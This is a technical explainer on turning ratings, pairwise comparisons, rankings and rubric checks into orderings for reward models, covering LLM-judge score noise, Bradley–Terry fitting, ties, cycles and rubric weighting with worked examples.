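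Picking the item with the higher score is no better than guessing in the worst case. If one reviewer reports true values between 0 and 1 and the other adds 1 to them, the second reviewer's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for every possible pair of reviewers.

A randomized rule does. It picks the higher-scored item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap / (1 + gap). Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.3, and the second reviewer adds 1:

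| Who scores the better item | Its score | The other item's score | Gap | Chance the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accurate reviewer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The generous reviewer | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 57% of the time. It works because any gap in favor of the worse item under one assignment is smaller than the gap in favor of the better item under the other. When the better item's leads under the two assignments are added, each reviewer contributes their function at the higher value minus their function at the lower value. The total must be positive, so if one lead is negative, the other is positive and larger in size.

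Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items. When each reviewer scores a random pair and every true ranking is equally likely, their method recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' orderings.

The practical gain is modest. In a simulation where one of the two reviewers adds 1 to their scores, the rule makes about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers are accurate, it makes about a quarter fewer, but choosing the item with the higher score would make none. The theorem also doesn't justify ordinary averaging. If m reviewers are split evenly between two items, one who adds m points raises their item's average by 2, which outweighs any true difference between values from 0 to 1. A bounded scale prevents a bias that large but still allows smaller ones.

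Wang and Shah also assume that a reviewer's scores agree with the ranking that reviewer would give. They note that this may fail in crowdsourced tasks where workers spend little time on each question. Much preference labelling is done this way.

### Scores from a model judge

A language model acting as a judge assigns a probability to each possible score and usually samples one, so it can give the same response a different score each time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation using 5,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Twelve model judges scored every response ten times on a 1–5 scale and ten times on a 1–10 scale.

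The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with some judges giving even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

Bunching produces ties. Girrbach and colleagues report how often each judge scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher, and how often it scored it at least as high. The difference between those figures is the share of ties:

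| Judge | 1–5: right | 1–5: tied | 1–5: wrong | 1–10: right | 1–10: tied | 1–10: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale reduced ties for every judge, but that isn't always an improvement. Llama's right answers rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3. InternLM's right answers rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so it separated the extra pairs no better than chance. For five of the 12 judges, wrong answers increased more than right ones.

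Inconsistent scores are especially harmful when a system keeps only the best response. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model judge scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables, three times over. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the attempts, but the top-scoring attempts were the same all three times for only 41% of the tables.

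Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges scored responses to 29 questions 50 times, and differences between repeats accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. If the repeats are independent, averaging three scores would cut that share to about 21%, and averaging ten to about 7%. Averaging does not remove any steady bias in the judge. It only makes the biased score more precise, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, points out.

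### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A developer who has access to the judge's probabilities can compute the average score without repeated sampling. The *probability-weighted score* is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. *TrustJudge* (2025) also uses this method. Suppose a judge gives response A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives response B a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted score is 4.4 for A and 3.8 for B.

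Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, using two sets of human-labelled pairs. Using a finer scale instead of the mean did not reduce ties for GPT-4o. Its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring can undo the benefit of weighted scores. Once the judge has written an assessment, it puts nearly all its probability on the score that matches it. With weighted scores, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right response 79.3% of the time without written reasoning and 72.7% with it, although for GPT-4o the difference was less than one percentage point.

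Girrbach and colleagues found gains for most of the judges they tested, and one serious failure. They compared weighted scores with ordinary 1–10 scores, breaking ties at random, on ten sets of pairs. They also had each judge score responses from 22 models to 1,000 prompts, and correlated the resulting order with a ranking by GPT-5 Mini:

| Judge | Pairs right, ordinary | Pairs right, weighted | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, weighted |
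|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Qwen3 14B's weighted scores were slightly negatively correlated with the reference ranking, though its ordinary scores were as good as Selene's. Another judge, Prometheus, didn't follow the prompt at all and produced no usable weighted scores. Girrbach and colleagues got a correlation of 0.46 from Qwen3 14B by training a *linear probe*, a simple model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations, but this requires labelled pairs and access to those activations.

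Before relying on weighted scores, a developer should check that the judge puts most of its probability on valid scores, and that the weighted scores correctly order a few pairs in which the better response is already known. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which could leave out part of the distribution on a 0–100 scale.

Weighting scores by probability also doesn't remove a cap on the scale. If a model judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 for response A and puts all of it on 5 for response B, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5, so B still ranks first.

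### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | What it repairs | How to notice that it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| More room at the top | Reversals and ties caused by a cap | Many responses get the top mark, and the order of their means changes when judges rescore a sample on a longer scale |
| Finer steps | Ties between responses that the judge can tell apart | Scores tie, but the judge picks the same winner each time when shown the pair |
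| Anchors in words | Different readings of the same point | Raters put shared responses in the same order but at different levels, and explain a given score differently |
| Per-rater correction | Steady leniency or strictness | Raters give the same reference responses different average scores |
| Averaging, or probability weights | Random variation between repeats | The same response gets different scores when the judge sees it again |

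Reference responses can also reveal drift if the same one appears near the start and end of a session. Averaging is best done after the other checks, because it makes a capped or biased score look more trustworthy without bringing it closer to the judge's utility.

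## Collecting comparisons and rankings

Pairwise comparisons avoid most of the problems with rating scales. They have no top score to limit how highly a judge can rate a good response, and a strict judge and a lenient one give the same answer whenever they agree on which response is better. But each comparison covers only two responses, so the developer has to choose which pairs to show, and that choice can change the ordering the scorer learns.

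### Which pairs to compare

Suppose a judge picks response A over B 75% of the time, and C over D 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score must be 1.1 above B's, and C's must be 1.1 above D's. These comparisons don't determine how A scores relative to C, because adding 100 to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predictions. Comparing one more pair, such as B and C, fixes this. In general, to score all the responses on one scale, the comparisons must link every response to every other, either directly or through other responses.

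Long chains of comparisons give imprecise estimates of the gap between the responses at either end. If the judge compares each response in a row of ten only with its neighbors, the estimated gap between the first and the last is the sum of nine estimated gaps and has roughly nine times the variance of one.

Preference data for language models usually have far fewer connections than that. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts the use of the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots with its use in reward modeling. The Arena data it cites include 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot takes part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least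 on the order of N log N comparisons.

A trained scorer avoids this problem by predicting scores from features of the text. If responses with clear steps win on thousands of prompts, the scorer will give a high score to clear steps in a response that no judge has seen. The features connect responses that were never compared, so their quality limits the quality of the ordering.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, quantify this idea with a measure they call connectivity. It is based on a ratio: how much two scorers disagree about score differences on the training pairs, divided by how much they disagree on the responses they will have to order in use. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take for any two scorers that the training method could produce. If it is close to zero, two scorers can agree on all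 the training pairs and still order those responses differently.

They trained a simple scorer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested all four scorers on responses from UltraFeedback, with a larger reward model deciding the correct winners:

| Training data | Average gap in learned scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
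| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two datasets despite its smaller gaps, which fits the theory. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The first two also emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Most of the results in the table fit equally well with the simple advice to collect comparisons of responses like the ones the scorer will have to order.

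Judges choose almost at random between two nearly equal responses, and almost always pick the better one when the gap is large. Comparing very unequal responses therefore gives little information about the size of the gap. For example, win rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to log-odds gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but a hundred comparisons can't reliably tell them apart.

In practice, pairs that are too similar seem to be the more common problem. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as the judge, so they could choose which pairs to compare. For each prompt, they generated ten responses and compared either the two the judge ranked in the middle or the two it ranked best and worst. Scorers trained on the middle pairs often failed to select better responses. Pairs drawn at random, as in ordinary data collection, were about as close in score as the middle pairs.

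Their remedy is to compare responses to *different* prompts. This helped substantially when responses to the same prompt were alike, and did no evident harm when they varied. I would be careful about applying this to human judges. A reward model scores every response on one scale, so its scores can always be used to compare a poem with a tax answer. A person may have no view on which is better, and best-of-n selection doesn't need that comparison because it only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

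### Ties and graded answers

Judges often find two responses equally good. A developer can drop such answers or count each tie as half a win for both sides, and this choice alone can reverse two responses. Suppose a judge compares A and B only with a third response, C:

| Pair | First response wins | C wins | Tie | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 20% | 10% | 70% | 67% | 55% |
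| B and C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Dropping the ties puts A above B. Keeping them puts B above A, because A was usually no better than C.

To train on ties, the developer gives each comparison a label Z between 0 and 1, where 1 means the first response won, 0 means it lost and 0.5 means they tied. The loss is the usual log loss, with Z in place of the true win probability. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the scorer predicts 50%, so ties pull the two scores together. The same loss handles graded answers, for example with 0.75 for "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that developers often pay for such grades and then waste them. They note that the Llama 3 team collected four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

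Liu and colleagues assume only that the average label for a pair equals the probability that a person drawn from the population prefers the first response. Since the loss is linear in Z, graded and plain labels then have the same average loss and lead to the same ordering, but graded labels are less noisy. If the true probability is 0.8, plain labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.16. A judge who may also call a tie could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, which keeps the average at 0.8 but reduces the variance to 0.06.

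Actual judges may mean something else by "slightly better", so Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the instructions. "Slightly better" would then mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. This definition is precise, but judges who use it have to predict a survey result rather than report their own preference.

To test the labels, they had a large reward model simulate judges who meet the assumption, and trained two small models on the results. The table shows how often the trained scorers picked the right response on RewardBench, a public test set:

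| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought most of the gain. On new pairs from the training dataset, however, the labels made almost no difference, with all scorers between 93% and 94%. The simulated judges were also designed to satisfy the assumption, so the results show how useful graded labels can be. The gain may be smaller with people who use the grades loosely.

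A second experiment kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, while making half of them ties lowered it slightly for both. Ties improved the predicted probabilities more clearly. Gemma's log loss against the simulated judge's probabilities was 6.48 without ties, which indicates extreme overconfidence, and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

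An older alternative, the Rao–Kupper model, predicts ties as a separate outcome. It adds a parameter λ to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that A wins with probability exp(g(A)) / (exp(g(A)) + λ exp(g(B))). If λ is 2 and the scores are equal, each response wins a third of the time and the rest are ties. Liu and colleagues consider this unnecessary for ordering responses, because developers would have to tune λ and add more parameters for finer grades. One advantage of the model is that a tie doesn't have to mean people are evenly split.

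### When the more frequent winner is worse on average

Imagine a reply, A, that teases the user, and a plain reply, B. The judge always values B at 0. On 60% of occasions the judge finds the teasing charming and values A at +1, and on the other 40% finds it insulting and values A at −3. A wins 60% of comparisons, but its mean utility is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6.

A scorer trained on comparisons ranks A first, while one trained on ratings ranks B first if the scale is long enough to record the −3. Both fit their data perfectly, and collecting more data only reinforces each scorer's ranking.

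A win rate measures how often A beats B, but not by how much. Let D be A's utility minus B's on a given occasion. A win rate above one half shows that the median of D is positive, but the mean can still be negative if D has a long negative tail.

The two agree when D is symmetric around its mean. This holds whenever the judge's noise is independent for the two responses and has the same distribution for both. Even if that distribution is skewed, subtracting one draw from another cancels the skew. The Bradley–Terry model can arise from skewed noise of this kind. Disagreements therefore come from comparing responses whose noise is distributed differently, such as a risky reply and a safe one. Jokes, strong opinions and shortcuts that occasionally go badly wrong are likely cases.

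Graded comparisons can put B back in first place. Suppose the judge calls A "slightly better" when it leads by 1, for a label of 0.75, and calls B "much better" when it leads by 3, for a label of 0. The average label is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, which puts B first. This violates the assumption of Liu and colleagues, because the average label no longer equals the win rate of 0.6. So even two versions of the pairwise format can teach opposite orderings, depending on whether the developer keeps the grades.

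Either ordering can be reasonable. A developer who wants the reply the judge will prefer more often should follow the plain comparisons. One worried about rare, serious failures should follow the mean, though this assumes that this judge means more by "three times as bad" than just "worse".

### What response times add

A developer can't tell from choice frequencies alone which of the two cases applies. If the judge valued A at −1 rather than −3 on the bad occasions, A would still win 60% of comparisons, but its mean utility would be +0.2. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) explains that, in general, nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. It shows that the time a person takes to choose can replace those assumptions.

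The idea is that people decide faster when the difference is larger. Suppose the judge takes 8 seconds when the replies are 1 apart and 3 seconds when they are 3 apart. A's wins then all take 8 seconds and B's all take 3. After 3 seconds, B has won 40% of all comparisons and A has won none. A takes the lead only after 8 seconds.

We can conclude that A has the higher mean utility only if, at every time limit, the share of comparisons A has won by then is at least as large as the share B has won. If faster choices always mean larger differences, this condition ensures that A leads by any given amount at least as often as B does, so the mean of D can't be negative. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe it as a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance, which Bond and Lang required of happiness surveys.

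In the example A fails this test, which correctly prevents a developer from concluding that A is better on average. B fails it too, because A is ahead after 8 seconds. The times show that B's wins are larger but not how much larger. If B's wins were 1.2 instead of 3, A's mean would be 0.6 − 0.48 = +0.12. So a developer can use response times to decide when to trust a majority, but in this case they don't determine the order of A and B.

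Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, under the further assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the judge never compared directly. If the chance of winning also depends only on the difference in utility, as it does under Bradley–Terry, the win rates of new pairs can be predicted too. They also prove that the standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology always produce data that meet their condition, but this doesn't show that a particular judge follows those models.

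Deciding time is harder to measure for judgments of text, because the judge spends most of the time reading, and a long response slows the judge down whether or not the choice is hard. Developers would have to separate reading time from deciding time, and a language model that acts as the judge has no comparable deciding time.

### Cycles and the choice of pairs

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. With all three pairs equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal scores. If one pair is missing, the result is very different:

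| Pairs collected | Learned order | Prediction for the missing pair | The judge's actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 99% of the time | C beats A 90% of the time |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 99% of the time | A beats B 90% of the time |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 99% of the time | B beats C 90% of the time |

Any of the three responses can come first, depending on which pair the developer leaves out. In each row the scorer matches the collected pairs exactly, so the developer can't detect this dependence from the training loss.

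Even if the developer includes every pair, A comes first whenever C–A is compared even slightly less often than the others. If C–A comes up half as often, the best scores are about 0.41 for A, 0 for B and −0.41 for C.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the general rule behind this. The average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average, over the pairs in the data, of

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

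where p is the judge's probability of picking the first response and q is the scorer's prediction. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Pairs that appear more often count for more in the average, so when no set of scores can match the judge, the trained scores are a compromise that favors the most common pairs.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the error that arises when a judge doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial judges with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, but only one followed the model exactly. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the same values for both judges. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the judge who followed the model, but only to 6.6 for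 the other.

They also give a condition under which Bradley–Terry is sure to fit. It concerns how the pairs come about. If, for each prompt, the winning response and the losing response come from two separate sources, independently of each other, the comparisons follow the model, and a response's score is the logarithm of how much more likely it is to come from the winners' source than from the losers'. For example:

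| Response | Share among winners | Share among losers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | log 3 = 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | log 1 = 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | log 0.2 = −1.61 |

Among pairs of A and B, A wins with weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loses with weight 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore wins 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 75% of the time, as expected from the gap of 1.10.

A developer can make winners and losers independent by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak one write all the losers. Bradley–Terry will then fit well, but the scores will measure how much a response resembles the strong model's writing. No judge compared the responses, so a judge might order them differently. If someone instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may not fit.

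### Learning the order without the probabilities

Sun and colleagues argue from order consistency that a scorer may not need the Bradley–Terry form if only the ordering matters. They assume that the judge picks the better of two responses at least half the time, and more often the further apart the two are in quality. Bradley–Terry's logistic curve meets this assumption, but so does any other rising curve.

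They propose a simpler method that breaks up the pairs, labels every response as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart. A response's score is the classifier's confidence that it is a winner. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models, two datasets and a reward model as the judge. They tested each scorer by having it select the best of 500 responses.

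The classifier generally selected better responses than Bradley–Terry, most clearly when the judge made many errors. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The paper treats error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic for human judges, so the classifier is a serious option.

The theory behind it is weaker than the experiments. The formal guarantee applies to a model that agrees with more than 85% of the judge's answers. If the judge is wrong 38% of the time, even a perfect ordering agrees with only 62% of them, too few for the guarantee to apply. The assumption about the judge also excludes the hardest cases. In the teasing example, if utility means the average, the judge picks the worse reply 60% of the time. If preferences are cyclic, no utility function fits them.

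Breaking up the pairs also discards the record of which opponent each response faced, which can distort the ranking. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and faces only opponents of utility 3, while B has a utility of 1 and faces only opponents of utility 0. A wins 27% of its comparisons and B wins 73%, so a classifier that learned these rates would rank B first. Bradley–Terry would account for this difference, as long as other comparisons connected the two sets of opponents. Random pairing, which Sun and colleagues used in most of their experiments, largely avoids the problem, but deliberately matching strong responses with each other would cause it.

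### Full rankings and top choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of four responses as three successive choices of the best remaining response. Asking only for the best response is much cheaper, but it gives the developer just the first of those choices. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) point out that complete judgments of a list are expensive and hard to trust, while search engine users reveal a partial preference for free by clicking on one or two results.

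If the Plackett–Luce model holds, top choices and full rankings lead to the same ordering given enough data, but top choices require many more lists to order the responses that seldom win. Suppose response C comes first in 2% of lists and response D in 1%. To be fairly sure that C is better, you need about 30 lists in which one of them comes first, which means collecting about 1,000 lists. About 30 full rankings would be enough, because each one shows which of the two the judge prefers.

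Many training methods then split each ranking into pairs, so that A, B, C becomes "A over B", "A over C" and "B over C". Liu and colleagues mention RRHF and PRO, two methods for training language models. RRHF adds up a loss over all such pairs, while PRO compares the best response with all the others, removes it and repeats. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B equals the Bradley–Terry probability for A and B, whatever else is in the list. Splitting a ranking into *all* its pairs therefore preserves both the ordering and the gaps.

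Keeping only the neighboring pairs from each ranking biases the estimated utility gaps. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A should rank above C 7.4 times as often as below it. Among rankings in which A and C are neighbors, the ratio is only about 4.2, because the rankings that place A furthest above C have B between them and are excluded. The estimated gap between A and C shrinks from 2 to 1.4.

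Even splitting a ranking into all its pairs has side effects. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so long rankings dominate training unless the developer adjusts their weight. Errors are also correlated across pairs from the same ranking. If the judge overlooks a good paragraph and puts the best of four responses last, three of the six pairs are wrong, and counting them as independent observations makes the data look more certain than they are.

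Rankings also hide cycles, because a list cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A. A judge with circular preferences has to break the cycle somewhere, so the pairs taken from the ranking will look consistent. A developer can detect circular preferences only by collecting separate comparisons.

### A near-duplicate in the list

Suppose a judge picks B over A in 60% of comparisons, and we then add a copy of B with a few words changed. The judge still prefers B's approach 60% of the time, but chooses between the two versions at random. The versions split B's support, as similar candidates do in an election, so the top choices are now A 40%, B 30% and the copy 30%. A scorer trained on these choices puts A first, although the same judge picks B more often when only A and B are on offer.

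The Plackett–Luce model rules this out because it implies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of two existing ones. B is 1.5 times as likely as A to win a comparison, so after the copy is added, under the model the shares must be 25% for A and 37.5% for each version of B. Real choices break this rule because the judge's opinions of the two versions are correlated, while the model treats the noise in each response as independent.

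Whether the reversal occurs depends on what the developer collects and how the scorer uses it. Suppose that on 60% of occasions the judge ranks both versions of B above A, and on 40% below it, with the two versions in random order:

| Data and model | Order learned | Predicted chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compared directly | B above A | 60% |
| Top choice from the list of three | A above B | 43% |
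| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce model | B above A | 67% |
| Full rankings split into all pairs, Bradley–Terry model | B above A | 60% |

Splitting the rankings gives the right answer because the copy's position doesn't affect whether B is above A. The Plackett–Luce model gets the order right but overestimates the gap, because after the judge picks one version of B, the other always beats A for second place, which counts as further evidence against A under the model.

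Near-duplicates are common when one language model writes the whole list. If five of six responses take B's approach and one takes A's, each version of B comes first only 12% of the time, while A still comes first 40% of the time. Training on top choices would then reward a response for being unusual. A developer can remove near-duplicates before the judge sees the list, or collect full rankings and split them. Masters and colleagues describe the listwise format as a single top choice, so it is the format in their proof most exposed to this problem.

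### Training losses and evaluation measures

Duchi and colleagues prove that common ways of training on pairs can fail to find the best ordering, even with unlimited data. Pu and colleagues prove that pairwise and listwise evaluation measures have the same best ordering. These results are compatible because the first concerns whether minimizing a training loss leads to the best score on an evaluation measure, while the second compares two evaluation measures.

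Duchi and colleagues want an ordering that contradicts as few of the judges' comparisons as possible, with stronger preferences counting for more. Finding one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck, can be minimized efficiently. So if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no convex loss can always lead to the best ordering.

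Duchi and colleagues show that this problem remains even when the best ordering is easy to find. A's lead over B is the number of times A beats B minus the number of times B beats A. In their *low-noise* setting, whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is at least the sum of those two leads, which rules out cycles. Two broad families of convex losses still fail in this setting, and one of them includes the usual log loss on pairs.

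A small example shows how:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 100 | A wins 60 | 20 |
| A and B | 10 | A wins 9 | 8 |
| B and C | 20 | B wins 11 | 2 |

A's lead over C is 20, which is more than 8 + 2, so the condition holds. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair and contradicts 50 of the 130 comparisons. Log loss gives scores of about 0.50 to A, 0 to C and −0.25 to B, which ranks C above B and contradicts 52 comparisons. B's heavy loss to A lowers B's score, while C's many comparisons with A keep C's score close to A's.

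None of this conflicts with the theorem of Masters and colleagues, which assumes realizability. Win rates of 60%, 90% and 55% violate that assumption because no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits them. Duchi and colleagues instead allow any preferences that meet the low-noise condition.

To fix this, Duchi and colleagues propose merging many partial judgments of the same list into something more complete, such as a full order or a score for each item, and then training on that. In the example, taking the majority winner of each pair gives the order A, B, C, which a scorer can learn easily. This method needs many judgments of the same responses, but most preference datasets have one per pair.

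Pu and colleagues consider a much simpler setting, in which each item has its own probability of being relevant. Ranking items by these probabilities is then optimal for both AUC and NDCG. The proof assumes a scorer that can learn any function, and for NDCG it also requires the items to be exchangeable, a condition on how their outcomes depend on each other. Prati and Johari's example of dependent items shows that some such condition is necessary.

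For scorers that fall short of this optimum, Pu and colleagues calculate the largest possible loss in NDCG for a given shortfall in AUC. This worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. The worst-case loss in AUC for a given shortfall in NDCG grows only with the logarithm of the length, or with the square of that logarithm. The difference matters for a search engine with thousands of results, but much less for a set of eight candidates.

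They also trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. A pairwise loss gave an AUC of 0.921 and an NDCG of 0.235 for the top ten films. A listwise loss gave almost the same AUC and a slightly higher NDCG, 0.243. A loss on single items did worst on both, at 0.905 and 0.214. The gap between the pairwise and listwise losses is small and comes from one dataset, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

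For open-ended responses, the most important assumption is that every item has its own probability of being relevant. These probabilities put the items in order before any training begins. A judge whose comparisons form a cycle provides no such probabilities, so the two kinds of measure have no ordering to share.

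## Scoring against a rubric

Unlike the other three formats, a rubric needs a formula to turn the judge's answers into an ordering. That ordering depends on which questions the rubric contains, how accurately the judge answers them, and whether adding up the answers is the right way to combine them.

### From criteria to a total

The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* call for 7 to 20 criteria per question, each a single sentence stating exactly what to look for. For a question about urinary tract stones, one criterion is that the response identifies a particular CT scan as the most sensitive test. Essential criteria get a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Pitfalls, which are common mistakes or omissions, get −1 or −2.

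The judge checks each response against each criterion. If s is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, the total is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Developers often divide this by the sum of the positive weights, so that a perfect response gets 1. All responses to a prompt share the same rubric, so the division doesn't change their order.

A rubric can score pitfalls in two ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which subtracts points from a response that makes the mistake and then raises any negative total to 0. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, responses that avoid the mistake earn the points instead. Every total is then higher by the same constant than it would be with subtraction, so the two methods give the same order as long as subtraction produces no negative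 totals. If subtraction gives two responses −1 and −3, both totals become 0 and the order of the responses is lost.

### Missing, overlapping and misjudged criteria

Three conditions must hold for the totals to rank responses as the judge would. The criteria must cover every difference between the responses that the judge cares about. The checks must be accurate. And there must be a set of weights that makes the total rise with the judge's utility.

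*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges code against generated criteria. One of its examples shows how easily a rubric can miss what matters. Two programs are meant to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on the cell and its two neighbors. The system picks the second program, and the five criteria listed as evidence concern colored output, visual appeal, longer runs, adjustable settings and applying the rule consistently to all cells.

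None of the five criteria covers whether the program has the right rule. The first program's rule gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible neighborhoods, so it prints a single dot drifting to the right instead of the pattern. CriterAlign picked the correct program, but a program with the wrong rule could have met the same criteria if it had colors and handled edges well. The second program also got credit for settings that users can adjust while it runs, which neither program has.

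Adding more criteria can create a different problem if they overlap, because a quality described by three criteria counts three times. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Errors in the checks can also change how much each criterion counts. Suppose criterion 1 is worth 3 points, and the judge passes 90% of the responses that meet it and 50% of those that don't. Meeting it then raises the chance of a pass by only 40 percentage points, so its effective weight is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If criterion 2 is worth 2 points, and the judge passes 95% of the responses that meet it and 5% of those that don't, its effective weight is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is higher than criterion 1's.

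| Response | Total with accurate checks | Average total with these errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, meets only criterion 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.8 |
| B, meets only criterion 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4 |

B comes first when A should, and repeating the checks only makes that result more certain. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a similar effect in graded checks, even when the judge correctly separates responses that meet a criterion from those that don't. If the judge gives these two groups 0.9 and 0.2 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion counts three and a half times as much as the second, though both have the same weight.

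In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, human auditors reviewed 600 checks by GPT-4o and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by points. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, so the effective weights of such criteria are the most likely to differ from their stated weights.

### A preference that no weights can express

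Even with complete criteria and perfect checks, a weighted sum may be unable to reproduce the judge's ordering. Suppose a judge likes citations in a correct answer, because they make it easy to verify, but dislikes them in a wrong answer, because they make it more convincing. The rubric gives a points for a correct answer and b points for citations. From best to worst, the judge's order is:

| Response | Total |
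|---|---|
| Correct, with citations | a + b |
| Correct, without citations | a |
| Wrong, without citations | 0 |
| Wrong, with citations | b |

The first response beats the second only if a + b is greater than a, so b must be positive. The third beats the fourth only if 0 is greater than b, so b must be negative. No number is both, so no weights give this order.

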